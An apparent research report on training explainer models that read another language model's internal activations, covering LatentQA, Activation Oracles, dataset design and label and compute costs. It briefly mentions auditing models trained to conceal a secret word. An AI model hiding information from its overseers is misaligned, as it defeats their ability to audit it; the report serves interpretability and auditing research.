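# Training language models to explain another model's activations: methods and costs

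## What an activation-decoding explainer is and what has to be paid for

An activation-decoding explainer is a language model that researchers train to put another language model's internal state into words. The model being studied, the subject model, turns text into long lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. The explainer takes some of these lists and a question in plain English, and writes an answer. Researchers use explainers mainly for auditing, because an auditor who sees only a model's output will miss information that the model holds but never reveals there. For example, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested their explainers in *Activation Oracles* on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it.

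An older tool, the linear probe, is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. It takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples for every property and can only return answers from a set fixed beforehand. An explainer accepts any question, but it is usually as large as the subject and must be trained.

### Activations, passes and fine-tuning

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector after layer ℓ is a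 running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in a form equivalent to

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where h₀ is the embedding and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer k contribute. This running sum is the residual stream. An activation, in the sense used from here on, is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer: a single vector, typically of several thousand numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens in a model of 32 layers yields 50 × 32 = 1,600 of them.

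A forward pass is one run of the model, from input tokens to a prediction of the next token. To write a sentence, the model makes a forward pass, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Training adds a backward pass. It starts from the loss, a measure of how badly the prediction missed the correct token, and works from the last layer back to the first, computing how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

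Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. It freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to one of the model's large matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the pair holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the about 16.8 million in the original (author's arithmetic). Most of the explainers discussed below are copies of the subject model with these matrices added.

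### One question, answered from activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) gave that name to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. In their example, a system prompt, a standing instruction that ordinary users don't see, tells the subject that it is Harry Potter. The user asks for a sentence with the word "antidote", and the subject replies that it saw Professor Snape brewing one.

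The researchers run the subject on this text and save the activations at the positions of the user's request after one chosen layer, called the read layer. In their main experiments, the subject is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the read layer is layer 15, near the middle of the model. The explainer then receives the prompt "? ? ? What is the assistant's persona?", where the question marks are placeholder tokens. At the write layer, which here is layer 0, the program replaces the vectors at those positions with saved activations. The forward pass then runs as usual. Attention carries information from the three altered positions to the words of the question and on to the answer, and the explainer writes that the persona is a wizard.

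The words "Harry Potter" don't appear in the explainer's prompt or at the positions whose activations it received. By the middle layers, the subject model's attention had already moved information from the system prompt into the positions of the user's request. The word "antidote" alone is a faint clue, though, so a single right answer of this kind proves little.

### The untrained forerunners

Researchers injected activations into prompts before they trained models to handle them. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, January 2024) described a general recipe. The first step is to run a model on a source prompt, extract one activation and, if desired, transform it. The second is to run a model on another prompt up to the chosen write layer, replace the vector at the placeholder with the activation, and let the computation finish. This second prompt serves the same purpose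 as the question given to a trained explainer. If it consists of repetitions such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", the model tends to repeat whatever the injected vector represents.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt made of short descriptions of known subjects to track how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, processes a name. They took the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" after successive layers. The output described a country in the United Kingdom for layers 1 and 2, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself from layer 6. They also tested whether the method could extract attributes from the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, such as a country's currency given only the activation of the country's name. Without any training data, the method was significantly more accurate than a trained probe on six of twelve tasks and about as good on five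 of the other six. However, the scoring was generous because an answer counted as correct if it appeared for any write layer, and a user who does not already know the answer cannot choose the layer this way.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *SelfIE*. Their standard prompt repeats the placeholder five times, then has the model begin a summary of the "message" it has been sent. They inject the activation at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. They tested whether the method could identify which of two states an object was in from descriptions of small text-game worlds. It recovered 60% to 80% of this information, about as much as a linear probe with 100 labelled examples. They also noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has described what the activation encodes. If the vector represents Mount Everest, for example, the output may add that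 Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. They therefore score each output word by how much the injection raises its probability, which separates the decoded content from the continuation.

### Why they are brittle, and what training changes

Both methods assume, as Chen and colleagues state openly, that a vector from one layer should remain readable at another because every layer adds to the same residual stream, giving vectors from different layers a common format. This is only partly true. After layer 15, the stream holds the embedding plus the output of thirty blocks. At layer 0 it holds only the embedding, and the first layers were trained on vectors of that simpler kind, so a middle-layer activation is unlike any input they saw in training. Barez and colleagues call this a key limitation of Patchscopes, because the injection can push the model's computation out of its normal range,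 so that the output distorts or loses part of what the activation held.

Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, began with an unmodified copy of the subject model. They fed it middle-to-late-layer activations in place of a token embedding, and it produced nonsense.

Injecting at a later layer, where the vectors look more alike, causes other problems. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they injected beyond roughly layer 20, probably because too few layers remained to carry the information to the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that a high write layer also lets information leak from the placeholder's original vector, which remains in all the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. An untrained method therefore has to balance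 these problems against those of injecting earlier, and the best compromise may differ between activations.

Small models also sometimes fail to follow the prompt, which can look like a failure to decode the activation. In the text-game test, 27% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 ignored the instruction to choose between the two states, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. When Chen and colleagues excluded those answers, the small models were about as accurate as the large one.

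Training deals with all of this at once. The explainer starts as a copy of the subject and is trained on many activations, each paired with a question and a known answer. Backpropagation adjusts its weights until it produces the right words from activations injected at the write layer. The mismatch between layer 15 and layer 0 remains, but the explainer learns to handle it. Early injection then becomes an advantage because the whole stack of layers can process the vector.

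Training gave a large gain in the comparisons that Pan and colleagues ran. Given the activation of a subject's name and a question about it, their trained explainer answered correctly 70% of the time on average over six relations, compared with 32% for an untrained Patchscope (author's averages of their scores). For a country's currency, the figures were 87% and 24%. In identifying hidden personas, the trained explainer led SelfIE by 76 to 77 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from the subject model's size, 8 billion parameters, at which Chen and colleagues had seen instruction-following suffer. The reported 32-point lead over linear probes is weaker evidence, because Pan and colleagues took the probe scores directly from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on GPT-J rather than Llama. The comparison with Patchscopes does not have that defect, and it is the relevant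 one for deciding whether training is worthwhile.

The trained methods appeared within a year and a half. Pan and colleagues posted LatentQA in December 2024 and published it at ICLR in 2026. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced Activation Oracles, general-purpose explainers trained on a broad mixture of tasks. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which learn without question-and-answer labels by turning an activation into text and then reconstructing the activation from that text.

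### A rule of thumb for compute

Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A full backward pass takes about 4, because it does two computations at each layer, each about as large as that layer's forward computation. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's input, which is needed to continue to earlier layers, and the other finds how the loss depends on the layer's weights. LoRA removes most of the second computation, but the first is still needed to compute gradients through the frozen layers.

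For 1,000 tokens and a model of 8 billion parameters, the rule gives 16 trillion FLOPs for the forward pass and 32 trillion for a full backward pass. For 70 billion parameters, it gives 140 and 280 trillion. These figures are the author's arithmetic and assume that the model uses all its parameters on every token. The rule leaves out the part of attention that takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, which is minor for short prompts but not for very long ones. Running time also depends on memory, idle hardware and processor speed, which the rule doesn't include.

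### The four costs

The costs are making labels, running the subject model, running and updating the explainer, and repeating the work for another subject model or setting.

Labels are the question-and-answer pairs, or other target texts, used to train the explainer. Nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means, so the labels have to come from something known about the text that produced it. Pan and colleagues paid for a commercial language model to write instructions, dialogues and questions. Karvonen and colleagues added tasks in which the target is the text before or after the activation, which is available for free in any corpus. The number of labels need not rise with the size of the subject, so their cost can stay flat while the other costs grow, unless the subject itself has to write the text.

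The subject model has to process every training prompt to produce the activations to be explained. This takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and each pass can stop at the read layer if no reply is needed. If the layers are of equal size, reading at half depth takes about half the compute of a full pass (author's arithmetic).

Updating the explainer requires a forward and a backward pass on each example. The explainer usually starts as a copy of the subject, so doubling the subject's parameters doubles the explainer's too. The compute needed to run the subject and to train the explainer then both double. Training still takes modest compute by the standards of the field. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples and report 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B, on two different types of Nvidia processor. That is nine times the GPU-hours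 for a model 8.75 times as large (author's arithmetic), which is close to proportional. In its post on Activation Oracles, Anthropic points out that once the explainer is trained, a single answer takes several forward passes, more than it took to produce the activation, whereas a probe takes almost no compute to run.

An explainer learns the vectors of one particular model, so a new subject may need a new explainer, depending on how different it is. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new explainer for every fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit it was meant for. That is often unnecessary. Karvonen and colleagues trained one oracle per base model and applied it unchanged to fine-tuned versions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports that autoencoders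 trained on an original model reconstruct the activations of its lightly fine-tuned descendants with little loss. The second result is limited to light fine-tuning, and neither covers a subject from a different model family. Even with the same subject, reading a different layer can require new training, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train each of their autoencoders for a single layer.

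## Writing questions and answers about activations

The labels have to come from the text that produced an activation, so whoever writes the training data first decides what the activation should contain and then writes a text that puts it there. Pan and colleagues place an instruction before an ordinary user message, run the subject model on both, and ask questions about the resulting activations, taking the answers from the instruction.

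The control is the instruction, the stimulus is the user's message, and the completion is the reply. Without a control, most messages produce nothing worth asking about, because the subject model answers almost all of them in its default style. If the model is first told that it is a pirate, even a reply about the colour of the sky involves a persona that questions can cover.

### From seed controls to questions

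Pan and colleagues begin with a handwritten list of controls in three categories. Goals are instructions for the subject to do something in its reply, such as make a pun. Personas are instructions to behave like a certain character, such as a survivalist. Extractive controls are information placed in the subject's context, such as a story about space or a fact about the 1996 Olympics.

They then use o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, to lengthen each list. In each call, they give the model a category and some examples and ask for five more. They also tell it to avoid nostalgia, calmness and joy and not to overuse the words "fleeting" and "hint", apparently because it produced these too often. Afterwards they remove duplicates, including controls that differ only in wording.

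Next, o1-preview expands each control into a dialogue of four turns. The user states the control, and the assistant agrees and explains how it will comply. The user then sends the stimulus, and the assistant replies as the control requires. The stimulus must not hint at the control, because an explainer could otherwise guess the control from the stimulus's topic. The prompt includes rejected examples, such as a user who mentions liking brain teasers when the control is to ask a paradoxical question. In the accepted version, the user only asks whether the assistant has any interesting thoughts to share. Pan and colleagues also show the model a reply about ocean plastic that is far too long, and one that calls the universe awe-inspiring instead of conveying awe.

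Finally, o1-preview writes the questions and answers in two calls, with five pairs per call. Descriptive questions ask what the assistant is doing or what it is like. Reasoning questions ask what the control implies for a situation outside the dialogue, for instance how the assistant would respond to someone under stress. Questions may not mention the control or be answerable from their wording alone.

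The finished dataset has 16,732 entries: 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 extractive examples. Karvonen and colleagues reused it and drew 64,000 training samples from it, which suggests that each entry is a dialogue with several questions attached.

### One dialogue, three kinds of example

In the example Pan and colleagues give, the control is an instruction for the assistant to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The stimulus is a message from a user who is thinking of setting ambitious goals but hesitates. In the completion, the assistant urges the user to aim high and adds that it easily surpassed its own last goal.

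This dialogue yields three kinds of training example, which differ in the positions whose activations the explainer receives. The questions and answers below are shortened.

| Activations from | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | In what way does the assistant craft its responses? | With brief touches of self-assured victory |
| Stimulus | How will the model express itself when asked about past difficulties? | With superiority and ease, as if overcoming them were almost second nature |
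| Stimulus and completion | How should the model contribute to a conversation about realistic expectations? | By suggesting that others may need them, while for itself extraordinary outcomes are the norm |

Pan and colleagues mix the three because they want one explainer that can describe a prompt, predict a reply before the subject writes it, and describe a finished exchange. With activations from the control, the explainer only has to rephrase the instruction. With activations from the completion, it could reconstruct the boast word for word and draw its conclusion from that, which is text inversion. The stimulus is the hardest case because it describes a hesitant user and nothing in its wording suggests a boastful assistant, so the answer has to come from information that the subject carried over from the control.

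### Hiding the control's activations

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the activation at the word "hubris" still contains the embedding of "hubris" in some form. An explainer that always received the control's activations could learn to pick out these embeddings and repeat the instruction. It would do well in training but fail on any text that doesn't state the answer.

Pan and colleagues prevent this shortcut with activation masking, which leaves out the control's activations in the second and third kinds of example. The subject still reads the whole dialogue, so masking limits only what the explainer receives.

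The control leaves its trace in the stimulus through attention. In simplified form, with a single attention head and no normalisation, the attention block of layer k adds the following vector to the residual stream at position t:

$$a_k^{t} = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W_k\, h_{k-1}^{s}$$

Here h is the residual stream at position s after the previous layer, and Wₖ is a learned matrix. The weights α, which the model computes for each text, add up to one and determine how much each position s contributes to position t. The sum covers position t and all earlier positions. Because the control comes before the stimulus, its vectors can enter the sum at every stimulus position in every layer, whereas a control placed after the stimulus would not affect those positions.

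How much of the instruction reaches the stimulus positions depends on the subject. Training rewarded the subject for predicting the next token, and a boastful reply is easier to predict when the positions just before it carry the instruction to boast. Training puts less pressure on the subject to move details that won't affect the reply. Attention can also copy a word's identity along with its meaning, so an explainer may still find "hubris" at a stimulus position. That is no longer cheating, because the subject itself copied the word there.

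In early experiments, Pan and colleagues found that an explainer trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalise. They say that masking, the mixture of data types and better completions were important for fixing this. They don't give separate figures for each, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from masking.

### Making the completion follow the control

If the subject doesn't follow its instruction, the label is false. For example, if the control is an instruction to be a pirate but the subject answers in its usual manner, the stored answer still describes a brash and fearless sailor. The explainer then learns to report a persona that the subject never took on.

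Pan and colleagues saw this happen with controls that merely began "Imagine you are". They responded in two ways. They worded the controls more emphatically, telling the subject to fill every response with the properties of the persona. They also had a more capable model write the whole dialogue, including the reply, which they consider the more robust method. They chose o1-preview for this because it followed controls better than the subject did.

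The drawback of the second remedy is that the subject reads a reply from o1-preview that it might never have written itself, so the activations at the reply positions come from a model processing another model's boast. The reply has no influence on activations at the stimulus positions, because it comes later in the text. A label at the stimulus positions is a prediction of the subject's behaviour, but it is based on o1-preview's behaviour, so it is correct only if the subject would also have obeyed the control.

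### A quarter, a half and all of the data

To find out whether more dialogues help, Pan and colleagues trained one explainer on a sampled quarter of the controls in each category, one on a sampled half, and one on the full set. The two samples contain about 4,180 and 8,370 controls in total (author's arithmetic). They tested all three explainers on 500 new controls, spread roughly evenly over the categories, after removing any that also occurred in the training data.

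The test loss fell as the dataset grew. Pan and colleagues plot the losses but give no table of values. The curves lie roughly between 1.00 and 1.10. If this is the usual average loss per token in natural logarithms, a reduction of 0.05 means the explainer assigns the correct tokens about 5% more probability on average (author's arithmetic).

That is a modest improvement for four times as many dialogues. It is also hard to interpret, because the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training questions, so part of the gain may come from imitating o1-preview's phrasing better. Pan and colleagues checked that larger models with a lower loss were also better at identifying hidden personas, but they did not repeat that check for larger datasets. The experiment does support their view that adding more dialogues of the same kind to the 16,732 would still help. They also concede that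 three types of control may be too few, which more dialogues of those types would not fix.

### Answers that the activations may not hold

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Activation Oracles lead author Adam Karvonen, make the sharpest criticism of the dataset in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They consider LatentQA low-quality and likely to make explainers vague. They say the control is often complicated and the question specific, which makes the answer hard to retrieve from the activations at all.

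Such examples do harm by teaching the explainer to guess. For an activation v, a question q and an answer y, training lowers the loss −log p(y | v, q). If v holds no information about y, the explainer can do no better than learn which answers usually follow q in the dataset, so it learns to give a fluent guess for any activation. Karvonen and colleagues observed this in their own oracles, which often answered even when their confidence was low, because nothing in training had taught them to express uncertainty.

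The extractive examples are probably the most likely to have answers that can't be recovered from the activations. A fact about the Olympics reaches the activations of a later message only if it is useful for the subject model's computation there. This is an inference from how attention works. Bauer and colleagues present the objection as their opinion and do not report what share of the answers is unrecoverable.

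Their charge of vagueness has some support in the paraphrased prompts that Pan and colleagues published with their paper, which include sample answers for o1-preview to imitate. One control is an instruction to make the user reflect on mortality, but none of the five descriptive answers for it mentions death. They describe "meaningful topics", "introspective themes" and an approach that invites deeper thought, which would fit many other controls. The answers for the next control, to express despair through paradoxes, are much more specific.

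Bauer and colleagues also object that the questions are about the contents of a prompt, so they do not direct the explainer towards the subject's own reasoning. Someone studying a reasoning model may want to know why it is about to abandon an approach, and questions about hubris or pirates do not prepare an explainer to answer that. Their remaining objection, that o1 is now outdated, matters less because an old model can write good questions if the design is sound. The sample answers on mortality suggest that the instructions were at least part of the problem.

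Training on the dataset's dialogues does evidently help with new tasks, but not reliably. Karvonen and colleagues trained one version of their oracle on this dataset alone. On three tests with models that conceal a secret, it came within the standard error of the best earlier methods that read a model's internals. However, its results were sensitive to the learning rate. On one of those tests, it reached 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, while an oracle trained on a broader mixture varied little over the same range.

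*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) studies how well vectors derived from scientific papers can be turned back into text. It sought to include LatentQA as a trained explainer for comparison, but could not reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint. The paper gives no score for LatentQA because comparison with a broken baseline would have unfairly favored the paper's own method. This is a problem with the released software more than with the dialogues, which Karvonen and colleagues used successfully with their own code.

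### Asking about the rest of a chain of thought

Bauer and colleagues replaced the dialogues with the subject's own chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. They instructed another model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, to cut each chain in two and write a question about the second part. The explainer then received activations from the first part only.

Sonnet 4.6 has to write questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part, since otherwise text inversion would be enough. The questions should also be plausibly answerable from the activations of that part, so that the explainer does not learn to guess. For example, a subject working on a geometry problem might write three lines of algebra, then switch to drawing a diagram in the fourth. Sonnet could cut the text after the third line and ask what the subject will do next. The activations might reveal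 the answer even though the algebra does not, if they already encode that the algebra is not working.

The answer is now based on what the subject did, whereas LatentQA assumes that the subject would follow an instruction. Sonnet 4.6 still cannot see the activations, so it cannot check whether they contain the answer. If the subject picks its words partly at random, it might also have continued differently from the same point, in which case no activation could have determined the answer. Bauer and colleagues warn that language models are not very good at writing questions for activation oracles or at judging the answers, and they advise reading the data by hand. Their chains also contained a disproportionate amount of mathematics.

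To measure the effect, they replaced only the LatentQA dialogues in the training recipe of Karvonen and colleagues with the new questions, keeping the other training tasks and the choice of layers the same. They scored the resulting oracles on AObench, their own test suite, where chance performance scores zero. They do not rely on training loss because, in their experience, it can fall without the oracle becoming more capable. The average score over three training runs with different random seeds rose from 0.244 to 0.310. No other change they made raised the score as much. Their complete recipe, which includes several other changes, reached 0.435, so the new questions account for about a third of the total gain (this report's calculation).

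They report that the answers also became more specific and followed instructions better. Hallucination, the invention of unsupported details, got worse at first. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the greater specificity, because an oracle's specific answers can be shown to be wrong more often than vague ones. This explanation is plausible and makes the early rise in errors less alarming, but users still have to deal with more specific statements that are wrong.

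The experiment is a fair test of one dataset against the other, but it does not show which objection to LatentQA was right, because the new data differ in the model that wrote the questions, the source of the text and the subject matter of the questions. The comparison also favours the new data somewhat. AObench includes tasks about reasoning in progress, such as predicting whether the subject is about to revise its approach, which resemble training on chains of thought more than training on personas. Its designers also tried to make the benchmark solvable and resistant to text inversion, the same two aims that guided the new questions. Bauer and colleagues call the overall improvement in capability marginal and note that language models acting as judges are noisy.

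### The price of the labels

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Bauer and colleagues state what their questions cost, but the published prompts allow an estimate for LatentQA. The bill for n dialogues is

$$C = n\,\bigl(p_{in}\,T_{in} + p_{out}\,(T_{text} + T_{hidden})\bigr)$$

where the two prices p are per token read and per token written, and each T is a number of tokens per dialogue. OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and marks the model's only snapshot as deprecated, so these are historical prices. The last term matters because o1-preview reasons at length before it answers. According to PromptHub's *o1-preview overview*, customers paid for those hidden tokens at the output rate.

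Each of the 16,732 entries is assumed to have taken three calls: one to expand the control, one for the descriptive questions and one for the reasoning questions. Judging by the length of the published prompts and samples, the three calls together had about 4,000 input tokens and about 750 visible output tokens. Nobody has published the amount of hidden reasoning, so the table gives three assumed values for it.

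| Hidden tokens per call (assumed) | Cost per dialogue | Cost of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.105 | about $1,800 |
| 1,000 | $0.285 | about $4,800 |
| 3,000 | $0.645 | about $10,800 |

In the middle case, each question-and-answer pair costs about 3 cents. The estimate omits the calls that produced new controls, any discarded drafts and the 500 test controls. It may also be too low for extractive examples, which can contain a whole story. But the cost would be about a tenth as high if the 16,732 entries were single questions rather than dialogues.

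Using a reasoning model accounted for most of the cost. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a report on the model's launch, gives the price of GPT-4o at the time as $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-4o, which produces no hidden reasoning, would have written the same amount of text for about $520 (author's arithmetic), but it is unclear whether it would have been as good at keeping hints out of the stimulus.

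A few thousand dollars is a small sum for a research project, but it is far more than the training costs. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the training runs of Karvonen and colleagues cost $30 for Qwen3-8B and $270 for Llama-3.3-70B. In the middle case, the written labels would have cost about 18 times as much as training the larger explainer and 160 times as much as training the smaller one (author's arithmetic). Cutting the cost of labels would therefore save more than cutting the cost of training, at least for whoever pays for the labels first.

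### Which labels carry over to another subject

Later users of LatentQA did not have to pay for its dialogues and labels. The dialogues are plain text and the labels describe the control instruction, so any model that can process the dialogues and would follow the instruction can serve as the subject. Researchers only have to run a new subject on the text to collect its activations.

Pan and colleagues showed this by training a second explainer for Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model that also accepts images, on the dialogues they had used for Llama. It identified 90% of hidden personas from a list of varied characters and 80% from a list of scientists only. SelfIE, the untrained method, identified 24% and 16% on the same model. Karvonen and colleagues used the dialogues for four more subjects: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They changed only how much of each dialogue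 the explainer receives. Half of their samples include activations from every token of the chosen part, as in Pan and colleagues' version, while the rest include only a window of one to three tokens near the end, which leaves far less text to reconstruct.

The $4,800 of the middle case comes to $1,200 for each of those four subjects, and less if more subjects use the same text. The cost doesn't grow with the subject's size, because o1-preview's price per token doesn't depend on which model later reads the text.

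Questions about a chain of thought cannot be reused for a new subject in this way. If Qwen abandons its algebra in the fourth line and a researcher feeds the first three lines to Llama, the activations are Llama's, but the stored answer still describes what Qwen did. Llama might have continued with the algebra. Researchers therefore have to generate new chains and pay for new questions for each subject. The compute for the chains grows in proportion to the subject's size, while the price of the questions depends on the length of the chains and the rates for the model that writes the questions.

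LatentQA's labels describe the prompt, so they can be reused with any subject model. Bauer and colleagues object to this property, but labels that describe one model's reasoning don't fit any other model. A laboratory that studies a single model for months can easily justify writing labels specific to it. A group that wants explainers for ten models has to weigh the gain of 0.066 on AObench against ten rounds of question writing, so the LatentQA dialogues remain attractive despite their faults.

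## Taking labels from text, existing datasets and the subject itself

Karvonen and colleagues trained their open-weight Activation Oracles on a million examples, of which only 64,000 came from the LatentQA dialogues. The other 936,000 needed hardly any writing, because 600,000 use stretches of ordinary text as labels and 336,000 use answers already recorded in public datasets. Researchers can also get labels from the subject model by having it write the text, or by altering something in its computation and recording how the output changes. These labels take more compute than labels from a corpus, but they describe what this particular model does rather than only what it read.

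### Context prediction

In context prediction, the explainer receives activations from one place in a text and must produce the words just before or after it. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The ferry was cancelled because of high winds, so the passengers spent the night in the terminal." A program picks a position at random, say "winds", runs the subject on the text and saves the activation at that position after one of the layers. It then chooses a direction and a length at random. If it chooses backwards and six, and each word is one token, the target is "ferry was cancelled because of high". The explainer's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder that receives the activation, and a request for the previous six tokens.

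For injected activations V, a request q and target tokens y₁ to y_J, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(y_j \mid V, q, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Half of the 600,000 examples contain a single activation, and the rest contain a run of neighbouring ones. The target is the preceding text in half of the examples and the following text in the other half. Karvonen and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 3.5 somewhat differently, using only preceding text as the target.

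The input positions and the target never overlap. If they did, the explainer could name the word "winds" just by recognizing its embedding, the shortcut that masking blocks in LatentQA. The activation at "winds" contains information about the earlier word "cancelled" only if attention carried it there. It contains none about the actual words after "winds", so to predict them the explainer has to use whatever the subject had computed about the likely continuation.

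Any text can serve as raw material. Karvonen and colleagues took half of theirs from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A single passage yields many examples. If the input and the target can each be 1 to 50 tokens long, a passage of 1,000 tokens allows nearly 5 million combinations of position, lengths and direction (author's arithmetic). Most of these are near-duplicates, so the useful number is much smaller, but running the subject over the passage once produces the activations for all of them. In a post about their work, Karvonen and colleagues compare the task to pre-training, the first phase of a language model's training, in which it learns by predicting unlabelled text.

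Their paper gives the length of inputs and targets as 1 to 20 tokens in the main text but 1 to 50 in the appendix. The size of the training set fits the appendix better. It has a million examples and about 65 million tokens, or 65 tokens per example. With the longer range, the placeholders and the target take up about 39 of these on average, which leaves 26 for the request and the formatting. With the shorter range, they take up 16, which leaves nearly 50, probably more than a one-line request needs (author's arithmetic, which assumes that examples of the other tasks are about as long). This is only an indication, so anyone reproducing the recipe should take the value from the released code.

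### Yes/no questions from existing datasets

The 336,000 classification examples come from seven datasets, 48,000 from each. They cover the sentiment of film reviews, true and false statements, factual relations, whether one sentence contradicts another, the gender of the person a text describes, the names a text mentions, and verb tense.

Turning them into questions takes little work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 wordings of the question for each task, and a program combines these with the stored labels. For the sentence "They played soccer yesterday", one question is whether the statement is in the present tense, and the answer is no. Two of the datasets already contain false examples. The others give only the correct label, so the program puts a wrong label into the question for a random half of the texts. For example, it pairs a report about a march in London with a question about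 some other place. This produces about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so an explainer can't do well by always giving the same one. Balanced training data doesn't guarantee balanced answers in use, though. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often default to "No" whatever the question.

Two thirds of these examples supply only one activation, taken from a random position one to five tokens before the end of the text. When Karvonen and colleagues always used the same position, the oracle generalised poorly to others. They favoured single activations because an explainer given activations from the whole sentence could solve many of the tasks by text inversion, which means recovering the input text. For example, if the explainer can recover the words "no wit" from a review that reads "contains no wit, only labored gags", it can classify the review as negative without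 detecting whether the subject represented it that way.

A balanced yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so the 336,000 labels hold no more than 42 kilobytes (author's arithmetic). The labels also describe the texts rather than the subject's activations. The correct answer for "The city of Paris is in Italy" is "no" even if the subject does not encode where Paris is. The example then trains the explainer to guess, as an unanswerable LatentQA question does. This is probably rare with facts this simple and subjects of 8 billion parameters or more.

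### What each part of the mixture adds

| Task | Examples | Share | Target | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | 60% | up to 20 or 50 tokens of text | web pages and chat logs |
| Yes/no questions | 336,000 | 33.6% | one word | existing datasets |
| LatentQA | 64,000 | 6.4% | a written answer | o1-preview |

Karvonen and colleagues did not tune these proportions much and report results for the ones they started with. They tested the parts by adding them one at a time, comparing an untrained model with models trained on LatentQA alone, LatentQA plus the yes/no questions, and the full mixture. The full mixture scored best in ten of the twelve pairs of a model and a test, and was within the margin of error of the best score in the other two.

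The gains were very uneven. With Qwen3-8B as the subject, an oracle trained on LatentQA alone did poorly at finding a secret word and at recovering facts about invented people that the researchers had trained into the subject. The yes/no questions helped, and context prediction helped more. With Claude Haiku 3.5, all the trained oracles scored within error of each other on recovering facts about the invented people.

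The training set also grows at each step in this series, from 64,000 to 400,000 to a million examples, so the gains could come from quantity alone. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, of three oracles on Qwen3-8B. The first trained on the 400,000 examples of LatentQA and yes/no questions. The second also trained on 400,000 examples, but 60% of them were context prediction and only 160,000 were of the other two kinds. It scored higher than the first on most of the tests. The third trained on the full million and did best overall.

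Karvonen and colleagues conclude that both variety and quantity help. The evidence for variety is a little weaker than it looks, because the comparison keeps the number of examples equal but not the amount of text. The 240,000 context examples contain roughly 2.5 or 6.1 million target tokens, depending on which range of lengths is right. If the researchers cut the other tasks in proportion, about 202,000 of the examples they replaced were yes/no questions with one-word answers (author's arithmetic). Some of the replaced examples were LatentQA ones with longer answers, but the oracle trained on the more varied mix probably still had more text to learn from. This hardly matters when choosing training data, since context examples need no labeling either way.

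Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle trained on one task after another forgot the earlier ones. They recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. They also tried training in two rounds, the first with 90% context prediction and 10% conversational questions, and the second with the shares reversed. They hoped the oracle would first learn to read activations and then to converse, but this brought no meaningful improvement.

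### Why the loss can fall without better answers

This task has an unlimited supply of free examples, but training on more of them may not improve the explainer's answers to questions. Bauer and colleagues distrust training loss in general, and this task's loss in particular. It falls very predictably as training goes on, even though the explainer may only be fitting surface statistics of the text.

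The loss formula suggests how this can happen. During training, the explainer sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each target token. Given "ferry was cancelled because", any language model can make a good guess at "of" without an activation. The activation matters most for the first few tokens, which have little or no target text before them, and for rare words such as names. Much of the loss on the other tokens depends on how well the explainer models ordinary web prose, and longer targets contain more of these tokens. An explainer can therefore lower its average loss by learning how web pages are usually phrased. This is an inference from the formula, and neither group reports the loss separately for early and late tokens.

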